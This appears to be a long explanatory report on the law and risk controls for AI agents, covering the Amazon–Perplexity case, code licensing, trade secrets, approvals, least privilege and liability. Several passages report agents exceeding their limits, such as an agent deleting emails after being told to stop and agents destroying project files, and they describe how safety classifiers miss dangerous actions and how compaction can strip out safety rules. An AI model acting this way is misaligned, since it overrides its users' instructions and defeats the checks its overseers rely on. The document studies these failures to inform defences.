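The leading case on shopping agents is about access to Amazon's store. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon then put up a technical barrier. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged in its complaint that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around the barrier.

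Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under the CFAA has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year.

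In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to temporarily keep the agent in its Comet browser out of Amazon's password-protected pages. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding of strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". About a week later the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order, and on 4 August it overturned it.

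The appeals court's reasoning followed the way Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out:

- The browser runs on the user's own computer and fetches the page from Amazon.
- The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
- Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
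- The assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

The court held that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. It also held that the assistant itself could not gain access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because the law refers to a person. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool," the court wrote, in a passage quoted by ZwillGen. The judges also noted that the CFAA is a criminal law and that Amazon's reading of it could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

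The ruling is narrow and may not apply to an agent that opens Amazon's pages from its developer's own servers. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid such direct connections. The court left open whether Amazon could win on other grounds and did not decide any copyright claim.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. This could matter if the accusation concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, because the court's ruling depended on how it does so.

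The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's agent. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps such details in secure storage and can't see them.

### Whether an agent may do what its user may do

Perplexity argues that a shopper who is allowed to buy something on Amazon is also allowed to have software do it. In court it argued that the only relevant access was by Comet's users, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla, EleutherAI and others supported Perplexity's appeal in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute was concerned instead that a broad reading of the CFAA could also outlaw the tools that journalists and researchers use to study online platforms through volunteers' accounts.

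Amazon compares Perplexity's conduct to trespass and says that using "code rather than a lockpick" makes it no less unlawful, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to stay away from businesses that don't want them, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. Both companies have money at stake. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, and Perplexity sells a product that does so.

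Whether an AI agent should identify itself to a shop is a separate question from whether the shop must admit it, and the case for identification is stronger. Riedl and Desai point out that the law on human agents also protects the people those agents deal with, who need to know whom an agent represents before deciding whether to do business. That supports telling Amazon that an agent is shopping. It does not by itself give Amazon a right to refuse the agent, although in practice a shop that can recognise agents can also block them.

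The principle that an agent may do whatever its user may do does not settle the main question, because the parties disagree about what the user may do. Amazon's customers accept conditions of use that, according to Amazon, ban unauthorised agents. If those conditions are binding, a customer who uses such an agent breaks them. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* suggests that the users may be the more appropriate legal target, and notes that Amazon first suspended customers' accounts but then reversed course.

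The principle also gives agents no extra rights under copyright. The analyst's subscription allowed one person to read the newsletter, so an agent with the same rights as the analyst would not be allowed to send the articles to 200 colleagues.

### Fair use

US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reviews how courts have applied the doctrine to AI.

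On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of summaries from the legal database Westlaw when it used them to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling doesn't settle whether training language models is fair use. In June 2025 two judges in California had ruled in favour of AI companies on fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted training on books but not keeping pirated copies, and Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta on the evidence before him but said that such copying would often be illegal.

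All three cases were about copying to train a model, and none decided whether an agent may copy a page while working for a user. Fetching one article for a subscriber to read is close to what any browser does and does the publisher little harm. Sending it to 200 people is harder to defend. If the newsletter costs $300 a year and 20 of those people would otherwise have subscribed, the publisher loses $6,000 a year.

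### A licensed function in a finished product

Suppose a company sells a photo-sorting program and keeps its source code private. A developer asks a coding agent to add support for an old image format. The agent searches the web, finds a suitable 120-line function in an open-source project and copies it. It renames the variables to match the company's style and leaves out the comment that named the author and the licence. The tests pass, the agent commits the change, and an automatic release sends the new version to 20,000 customers that night.

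The function was under the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence. Anyone may use, change and sell GPL code, but whoever distributes a program derived from it must offer that program's source code on the same terms. The company broke this condition by shipping the function in a closed-source program. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement.

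A chatbot could have returned the same 120 lines, but the developer would have had to paste them in and might have asked where they came from. With the agent, several people and tools could have detected the copying, but each could easily have missed it.

| Who could notice | What they could see | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The licence on the project's page | Nobody told it to check licences |
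| The developer | 120 new lines | The lines work and look like the company's own |
| A licence checker | Declared libraries and licence notices | The copied function has neither |
| A code-matching tool | Similarity to public code | The company may not use one, and rewriting can defeat it |
| The original author | The finished program | The source is private, so the author has to look for traces |

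*Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026) notes that directly copied code typically leaves no trace, unlike a library that a project declares. People dropped licence notices long before AI, and *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025) suggests that code from language models could make the problem worse. Tools such as *CodeGenLink* (2025) look for the likely origin and licence of generated code, but somebody has to run them before the release.

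Later reviewers may not know that an agent wrote the code. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) examined 22,854 popular code repositories, about a quarter of which had instructions for agents. Among rules on commit messages, more prohibited crediting an AI than required it. Rules on pull requests, in which someone proposes a change to a project, more often required disclosure. A log of the pages the agent opened would be more useful than a credit, which would not show where the agent found a function.

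#### What removal costs

In an invented example, a developer who notices the copied function before the commit could write a replacement in three hours at $80 an hour, for $240. After the release, the company would want someone who has not seen the original to write the replacement, and it would also have to search for other copied code and retest the program. If this takes seven eight-hour days at the same rate, it costs $4,480. Ten hours of legal advice at $400 an hour bring the total to $8,480, about 35 times the cost of catching the function early.

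That figure excludes any payment to the author. Removing the function stops new infringement but does not undo the infringement in copies already on customers' computers. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a software company found that an employee had put a competitor's code into its product. Eight programmers who had not worked on that version spent about six months rewriting it. The court held that the new version did not infringe, but the company still owed $364,444 for the old one.

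Under the current version of the GPL, a company that stops violating the licence gets its rights back permanently if the copyright holder does not complain within 60 days. A first-time violator also gets them back if it fixes the problem within 30 days of a complaint. The company could instead buy a separate licence or publish its own source code. Companies that had left BusyBox's source code out of their products often agreed in settlements to release it. A court would be more likely to award damages or stop further distribution than to order a company to publish its own code.

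### How often coding agents copy licensed code

The available tests give only a rough idea. LiCoEval, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues published in 2025, tested 14 language models. Between 0.88% and 2.01% of the code they wrote was strikingly similar to existing open-source code, and most of the models failed to give accurate licence information. If 1% of an agent's functions were copies and the copies were independent, a program with 200 such functions would contain at least one

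1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

of the time. But the benchmark asked models to complete functions that resembled existing ones, so the rate in a company's own project could be much lower.

*A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which GPT-4 wrote more than 70,000 Java functions from the outlines of copyleft ones. The model was more likely to reproduce the original function when given more of the surrounding code, and asking it not to copy had no reliable effect. The surrounding code came from the original project, so the finding matters more for an agent extending a copyleft program than for one working on unrelated code.

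Both experiments tested what models had memorised. An agent can also look up code online, as in the photo program, but there seems to be no published test of how often agents do this and leave out the notice.

### The chardet rewrite

Agents can also rewrite a whole program, and developers disagree about whether the old licence still applies to the result. Chardet is a widely used Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim wrote it and released version 1.0 in 2006. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) recounts that it had always been under the LGPL, a less restrictive relative of the GPL. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, its maintainer for many years, released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which lets companies use the code in closed products if they keep the licence notice. He described the new version as rewritten from scratch with an AI coding agent.

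Pilgrim objected that people who had been exposed to the old code could not drop its licence. The traditional way to avoid this objection is a clean room, in which one team studies the old program and writes a specification, and another team that has never seen the code writes the new program from it. Blanchard knew the old code well, and the model may have been trained on it. However, Ronacher (2026) writes that Blanchard gave the agent only the library's programming interface and tests. Ronacher calls himself "a very biased person" on this matter because he had long wanted chardet under another licence.

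A clean room is useful evidence, but copyright law doesn't require one. Someone who knows a program can write a new one that copies none of its protected expression. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL because, as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in it. Fontana said his comment, reproduced in Willison (2026), was not legal advice.

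tuananh (2026), in *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite*, raises the opposite problem. US courts require a human author, so if an AI wrote the new chardet, Blanchard may have no copyright to license. The post relies on the Supreme Court's decision in March 2026 not to hear an appeal about AI-generated material. But such a refusal sets no precedent, and the case concerned a picture whose creator had named the AI as its only author. A programmer who directs and edits an agent's work may own at least parts of the result. For chardet's users the difference is small, because anyone could use code without copyright anyway. It matters more to a company that wants to stop competitors from copying what its agents write.

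#### What a similarity score can show

Blanchard replied to Pilgrim that a program called JPlag had found a maximum similarity of 1.29% between the new version and the previous one. JPlag ignores names and layout, converts each program into a sequence of basic elements and reports how much of the sequences matches. Moumoula and colleagues tested how meaningful a low score is by having agents rewrite six copyleft Python projects with access to the original code.

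In the main experiment, three agents rewrote each project from scratch three times, producing 54 rewrites. Of these, 42 scored below 25% similarity, and 34 of the 42 also passed tests comparing their behaviour with the original's. An initial rewrite took a median of 30 minutes. The researchers chose the 25% threshold themselves, but 22 of the rewrites scored no higher than 10.5%, a level that rewrites of different projects also reached. A low score therefore can't show that an agent worked without the original.

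The lowest score among the rewrites was 1.8%, still higher than chardet's. This slightly favours Blanchard, but the projects were too different from chardet for the gap to mean much. Five of the six rely heavily on outside machine-learning libraries, while chardet's value lies in its own algorithms.

The scores also varied a lot between identical runs. When the same agent rewrote one project three times with the same prompt, the results were 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Someone who wants a low score can simply run the agent again. With a 42 in 54 chance of scoring below 25% each time, the chance that at least one of three runs does so is

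1 − (12/54)³ ≈ 99%

In the experiment, this happened for all 18 combinations of agent and project, so anyone shown a single low score should ask how many runs there were.

The researchers also looked for traces of the original, such as its outside libraries and distinctive text. The rewrites shared far more of these features with the originals than unrelated projects did, but about as many as new programs that one of the researchers wrote for the same tasks without copying. This is because software for the same task needs similar parts. This second comparison is weak, because there was only one new program per project and the researcher who wrote it had read the originals.

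Some agents left original files in place. One rewrite by GPT-5.4 mini scored 75% for this reason, although the prompt specified a completely new structure. A company that relied on an agent to replace copyleft code could ship some of that code unchanged. Tests would not reveal this, because the original code would pass them.

Moumoula and colleagues conclude that a claim of independence needs a record of the prompts, the agent's actions and the files it could open. A company can create a partial clean room by keeping the original out of the agent's reach and saving this record, but it can't remove the original from the model's training data.

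### When disclosure ends a trade secret

Copyright survives publication, but a trade secret ends once the information is generally known. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU law has similar conditions.

Suppose a paint maker's AI agent answers customers' technical questions and mistakenly emails one of them a valuable secret formula. The company may still be able to keep the formula's legal protection. Under US law, a recipient who knows or should know that a secret arrived by accident can be liable for using it, unless they had already made significant changes in reliance on it. The company therefore has to notice the mistake quickly and tell the customer. It is in a better position if the customer had already agreed to keep its information confidential.

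If the agent instead puts the formula on a public help page, competitors can read it and search engines can copy it. Deleting the page within minutes might keep the formula secret, but deleting it after several months almost certainly would not. If the formula would have remained valuable for ten years, the company could lose up to $2 million, before any discount for the later years. It would also have no one to sue for theft, because its own agent published the formula.

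An employee who types a secret into a chatbot also discloses it to the chatbot's provider. Under a business contract with confidentiality terms, this may be no riskier than storing the secret with an outside company, but a consumer account might offer less protection. The employee at least knows what they typed, but when an agent sends a file, its owner may not know what was sent or when, and so may not contact the recipient in time to protect the secret.

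An agent's access can also weaken the legal protection of secrets it never discloses. If the paint maker lets an agent read every file and publish without checks, a competitor accused of stealing another formula could argue that the company did not take reasonable measures to keep it secret. A court's response is hard to predict because there is little case law on agents. No reliable count exists of the trade secrets that agents have disclosed, and companies have good reason not to publicise such losses.

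Secrecy may be especially important for software that agents write. If some of that code has no copyright, competitors could be free to use it once it is published, so keeping it secret would be the owner's main protection.

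## Limits, approvals and ways to undo an action

An organisation can reduce the expected loss from an agent by preventing errors, catching more of them before they take effect, or limiting the damage from the rest. The unchecked invoice agent lost $5,050 per 1,000 payments. If one control halved its errors, another caught half of the remaining ones, and a third control halved the average loss per uncaught error, the expected loss would fall to about $631. The loss would be higher if the checks mainly caught errors that cost little.

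| Part of the loss | Controls | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent can make | Least privilege, narrow tools | It can pay only suppliers already on file |
| Errors that nobody catches | Tests, automatic checks, human approval | Software compares each payment with the purchase order |
| Loss from each error | Caps, rate limits, backups, staged changes, delays | Payments wait until 5 p.m., and staff can cancel them before then |

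### Rules in the prompt and rules in the system

A company can limit its agent's payments by writing "never pay more than $1,000" in the prompt or by setting its payment software to reject larger amounts. The model may not follow the prompt, or may give more weight to other text in its input. The software limit applies whatever the model outputs, as long as the agent can't change the software or pay by another route.

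The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting emails after commands to stop belonged to Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026 she had asked it to suggest emails to delete but do nothing until she agreed. In a post that Willison reproduces, she explains that this instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to save space. Her instruction was lost in the process. If the agent had been given permission only to read her mail, it could not have deleted anything even after losing the instruction.

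*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 38 of them the model had ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its context. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its context. *Governance Decay* (2026) adds that an attacker could cause a safety rule to be removed during compaction, when the agent's context is shortened.

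Agents may be especially likely to break prohibitions in long conversations. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated debugging session with three requirements and five prohibitions. As the conversation grew longer, models broke the prohibitions more often but kept following the requirements. A company that checked only the requirements would have missed these violations.

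*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tested agents running on four models with six data-handling rules. In one set-up the rules were only in the agents' prompt, and in the other, software between the agents and their tools also enforced them. With the software, the rate of failures in the agents' recorded steps fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, and the rate at which they disclosed exact protected values fell from 27.5% to 3.7%. The agents followed the expected sequence of tool calls about equally often in both set-ups, though this doesn't show whether they completed the whole request.

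Fixed rules work only for what software can check. Payment software can compare an amount with a limit, but no simple rule can determine whether a client needs to know why someone is busy on Tuesday. A rule also has to cover the effect of an action, not just one way of producing it. Zhong and colleagues describe filters that blocked the usual command for deleting a file but not a line of Python that did the same thing.

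### Least privilege in practice

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides it into five levels, which could work like this for the agent that refunded the cracked kettle:

- Tools: the agent can look up orders, make refunds and send emails, but can't change prices.
- Calls: the refund tool works only after the agent has looked up the order.
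- Inputs: a refund can't exceed the price paid, and the money always goes back to the original card.
- Data: the lookup returns the order's date and price but not the customer's other purchases.
- Delegation: if the agent asks a second agent to translate an email, the second agent can't make refunds.

Companies can't count on agents to limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time.

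Limits that are too tight can also lead users to turn them off. One user in Zhong and colleagues' collection turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring how often a system blocks legitimate actions and how much delay and work it causes, as well as how many attacks it stops.

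A company can also start with a small rollout. IMDA describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, who could use them only on lower-risk systems and without outside MCP servers. This limited the damage from early mistakes, but developers elsewhere in government had to wait.

### Automatic checks

A check before execution can be a few lines of code that compare a tool call with the company's records. For example, it could reject a refund for an order that the company has already refunded. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested simple checks like this and found that they can help agents complete more tasks, because some of the blocked actions would have silently corrupted the records.

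Other checks use a model, such as the classifier that reviews potentially damaging commands in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might otherwise lead it to allow a bad action.

The classifier works in two stages. The first wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second checks flagged actions more carefully. Adding it reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%, a figure based on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

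### Do people read what they approve?

People may approve actions without reading them because of automation bias or because frequent requests cause alert fatigue, also called approval fatigue. IAPP quotes an Anthropic policy head who compares constant requests to cookie banners, which people dismiss without reading. Automation bias and fatigue are hard to tell apart from outside. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

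Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate doesn't show how many requests they read, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if that many were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but their reasons may be unrelated to safety.

An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

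Human reviewers caught only six commands that the automatic check missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If a clerk caught 13.6% of the invoice agent's errors, approval would save about $687 per 1,000 payments, so it would be worth paying for only if each review cost less than 69 cents.

Anthropic sells the product with the automatic check, and testers may be less careful with a test project than with their own. But data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic also found that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Users chose their own mode, so both differences may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic still recommends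 human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

#### Approval by people who don't program

People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

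| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The blocking rates may be higher than in Anthropic's experiment because there were fewer requests and each described the action in plain language. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most people did. But in the group asked to approve every action, 35% let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

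In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved 46% of them. An automatic check that only asks a person to decide is therefore much weaker than one that blocks the action.

Setting rules in advance did not help much because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, people in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The comparison is slightly weaker than a fully randomized experiment because Yan recruited some extra participants only for this group.

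#### Fewer and better requests

Even an attentive person may not have enough information to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain that information, as with the volume ID in the PocketOS command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human approval is meaningful only if the person can independently see what the agent is doing. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests could also state whether the user can undo the action.

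Another approach is to require a person's approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, but only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions would need about eight approvals. However, Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic often couldn't see the customer's wider system. Identifying which actions are irreversible is also difficult. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft reversibility classes for 481 tools with the labels that came with the tools, and the two differed for 118.

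Experienced users of Claude Code already seem to rely less on approving each step. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. This suggests that some of them monitor the agent's work, but monitoring does little to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

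IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action, and how quickly they respond, to detect careless approval. But a low rejection rate could also mean the agent makes few mistakes. Planting a few harmless test requests that reviewers ought to reject, much as Anthropic's vendor did, would show more clearly whether they are checking carefully.

### The Dayos tiers

Dayos used its scores for severity, reversibility and ease of review to decide in advance which IT tickets need a person. IMDA's case study gives the resulting tiers.

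| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Act once the employee who asked has confirmed; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Wrong data mappings, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live systems, security or permissions | Nothing; people do this work |

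Out of 1,000 tickets, engineers would review 300 proposals and handle 100 tickets themselves. They would have more time for each decision than if they had to approve everything the agent did.

The agent judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, so a security change that it mistakes for a routine request could skip the engineer. The categories also seem to overlap, since granting an access request often means changing someone's permissions. Dayos could reduce this risk by giving the agent an account that can't make security changes, so that any it attempted by mistake would fail. It's unclear from the case study whether Dayos has done this.

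Dayos is reporting on itself, and it sells the platform the agent runs on. It says it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. But it gives no error rates and doesn't say how many automatic actions staff had to reverse. The example therefore shows a sensible way to divide the work, but not how much harm this division prevents.

### Caps, delays and staged changes

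Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware outside the model then checks every action and blocks any that exceeds the agent's authority. This case study, also in IMDA's framework, again comes from a company that sells the technology.

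Suppose base salaries total $200,000 and the margin is 5%, so the ceiling is $210,000. If the agent adds a zero to a $5,000 salary, the total rises by $45,000 and the hardware blocks the transfer. But if it swaps two employees' salaries, the total stays the same and the transfer goes through. A cap also has to stop the action. The US market-access rule requires brokers' credit limits to do this, but Knight Capital's limit did not.

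Rate limits reduce the damage from a repeated error. With a limit of 100 payments an hour, the invoice agent that misread a supplier's new layout would lose about $50,500 in an hour instead of about $1 million. But paying 1,000 ordinary invoices would take ten hours.

A delay before an action takes effect gives staff time to cancel it. For example, a company could hold supplier payments until the evening, as long as someone checks them before they go out. The delay before a share trade settles comes too late, because the trade is already binding.

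Staging applies the same idea to files. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files have changed and lets it return to an earlier version. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage. In one task, a code formatter deleted documents.

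Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, by stopping to ask the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them before they reached the real files.

Staging did not make ordinary work harder. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the user had to step in 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. However, the 11 test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to notice. In a large project, the user might approve a long list of changes as carelessly as they would a series of permission requests.

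### Backups and compensating actions

A backup protects files only if the agent can't delete it too, as PocketOS discovered. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 40% of the harmful cases with a known outcome involved damage that nobody could fully repair.

Restoring the agent is different from restoring its files. Wang and colleagues estimated that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

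A restored agent can also repeat a payment it has already made. Payment services often prevent this with an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request. But an agent may write the request differently the second time and produce a new key. Basing the key on the invoice number would avoid this problem.

When an agent acts in other companies' systems, developers can pair each step with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) proposes working out the compensating actions before the user approves the original action, so the user can see how to undo it. Compensating actions may not fully restore the original situation, since an airline, for example, may charge for a cancellation.

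These methods are still uncommon in research on agents with lasting memory. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to reverse changes, and even fewer included a way to undo outside effects such as payments.

### Matching the control to the harm

| Harm | Controls that can help | A control that does little |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | Staged changes, separate backups | A spending cap |
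| Leaked data | Limits on what the agent can read and whom it can contact | A backup |
| Wrong payments | A fixed list of recipients, caps, a delay before payment | Restoring the agent's earlier state |
| Biased decisions | Tests with matched profiles, comparing results across groups | A spending cap |
| Copied licensed code | A code-matching check before release | Blocking private files, if the code is public |

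A data leak generally can't be undone. Changing a leaked password partly fixes the problem, but a patient has no similar remedy for a leaked diagnosis. For an agent that handles medical records, limits on what it can read are therefore more important than a good backup.

Human approval also works better against some harms than others. A clerk can catch a wrong payment by comparing it with the invoice, but a recruiter who approves rejections one at a time can't see a pattern of bias.

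## Who is legally responsible

Nobody can sue an AI agent or collect money from one, because the law doesn't treat software as a person. Anyone harmed by an agent's mistake has to claim against a person or a company, and several may have contributed to it.

Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Suppose its user had set a $10 limit and wants the other $21.43 back. Suppose also that an employer's hiring agent rejects an applicant because of her age.

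| Who might have to pay | The eggs | The rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| User | Probably owes the shop the full price | The recruiter who ran the agent is rarely liable personally |
| Deployer | The same person as the user | The employer is the usual defendant |
| Product maker | May owe a refund if it promised that the agent would keep to a limit | May be liable if it counts as the employer's agent |
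| Model developer | Hard to sue without a contract | Largely untested |

The shop did nothing wrong and could not have known about the limit. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviews it. The user's best claim is against the company that sold the agent, but the company's terms may exclude such losses, and few people would go to court over $21.43. A claim against the model developer would be even harder, because US courts rarely compensate a purely financial loss when the two sides had no contract.

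A job applicant has a simpler claim, because an employer can't pass its responsibility on to a supplier. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law has made this very clear.

### Authority, loyalty and disclosure

The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others, such as a buyer who bids at auctions for a collector. The collector is the principal and the buyer is the agent. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, both must agree to the relationship, and the agent must act for the principal's benefit and under the principal's control. Software can't agree to anything and has no money to pay for a breach of duty, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Courts can still use agency law as an analogy when they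 decide who bears a loss.

Legal responsibility would depend partly on what the agent had authority to do. Actual authority covers the principal's instructions and whatever the agent reasonably believes is necessary to carry them out. In Riedl and Desai's example, someone tells an assistant to send a document overnight for at most $100. If the assistant picks a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable, that is probably within the assistant's authority. Spending $150 is not, and the assistant may have to pay the extra $50. If an AI agent overspends, the user, the seller or one of the companies behind the agent has to pay that $50.

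Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. If a principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised to do something, the principal is bound when the agent does it. The shop that sold the cracked kettle let its agent answer refund requests, and customers couldn't see that refunds above $100 needed a supervisor. By analogy, the shop would probably have to honour a $150 refund that the agent had promised. A customer who used hidden instructions to obtain the promise could not claim to have believed that the agent was authorised to make it.

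US credit card law limits a cardholder's loss to $50 when a person without actual, implied or apparent authority uses the card. It's unclear whether software counts as a "person". The limit doesn't apply if the cardholder benefited from the purchase, and the user received the eggs.

A human agent also owes the principal loyalty. Suppose an AI agent finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 elsewhere because its maker has a deal with the second seller. Riedl and Desai note that a human agent who did this would breach that duty. With an AI agent, the duty would have to fall on the company that runs it, but agency law doesn't clearly impose it on that company. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

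Under agency law, an agent who hides the principal is personally bound by the contract, which gives outsiders a remedy when they don't know whom they are dealing with. This remedy is worthless against software, which strengthens the case for requiring AI agents to identify the people they act for.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for information its software gives customers. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 in total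 and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

Air Canada argued, without giving reasons, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a claim often attributed to the airline itself. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for the whole site. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

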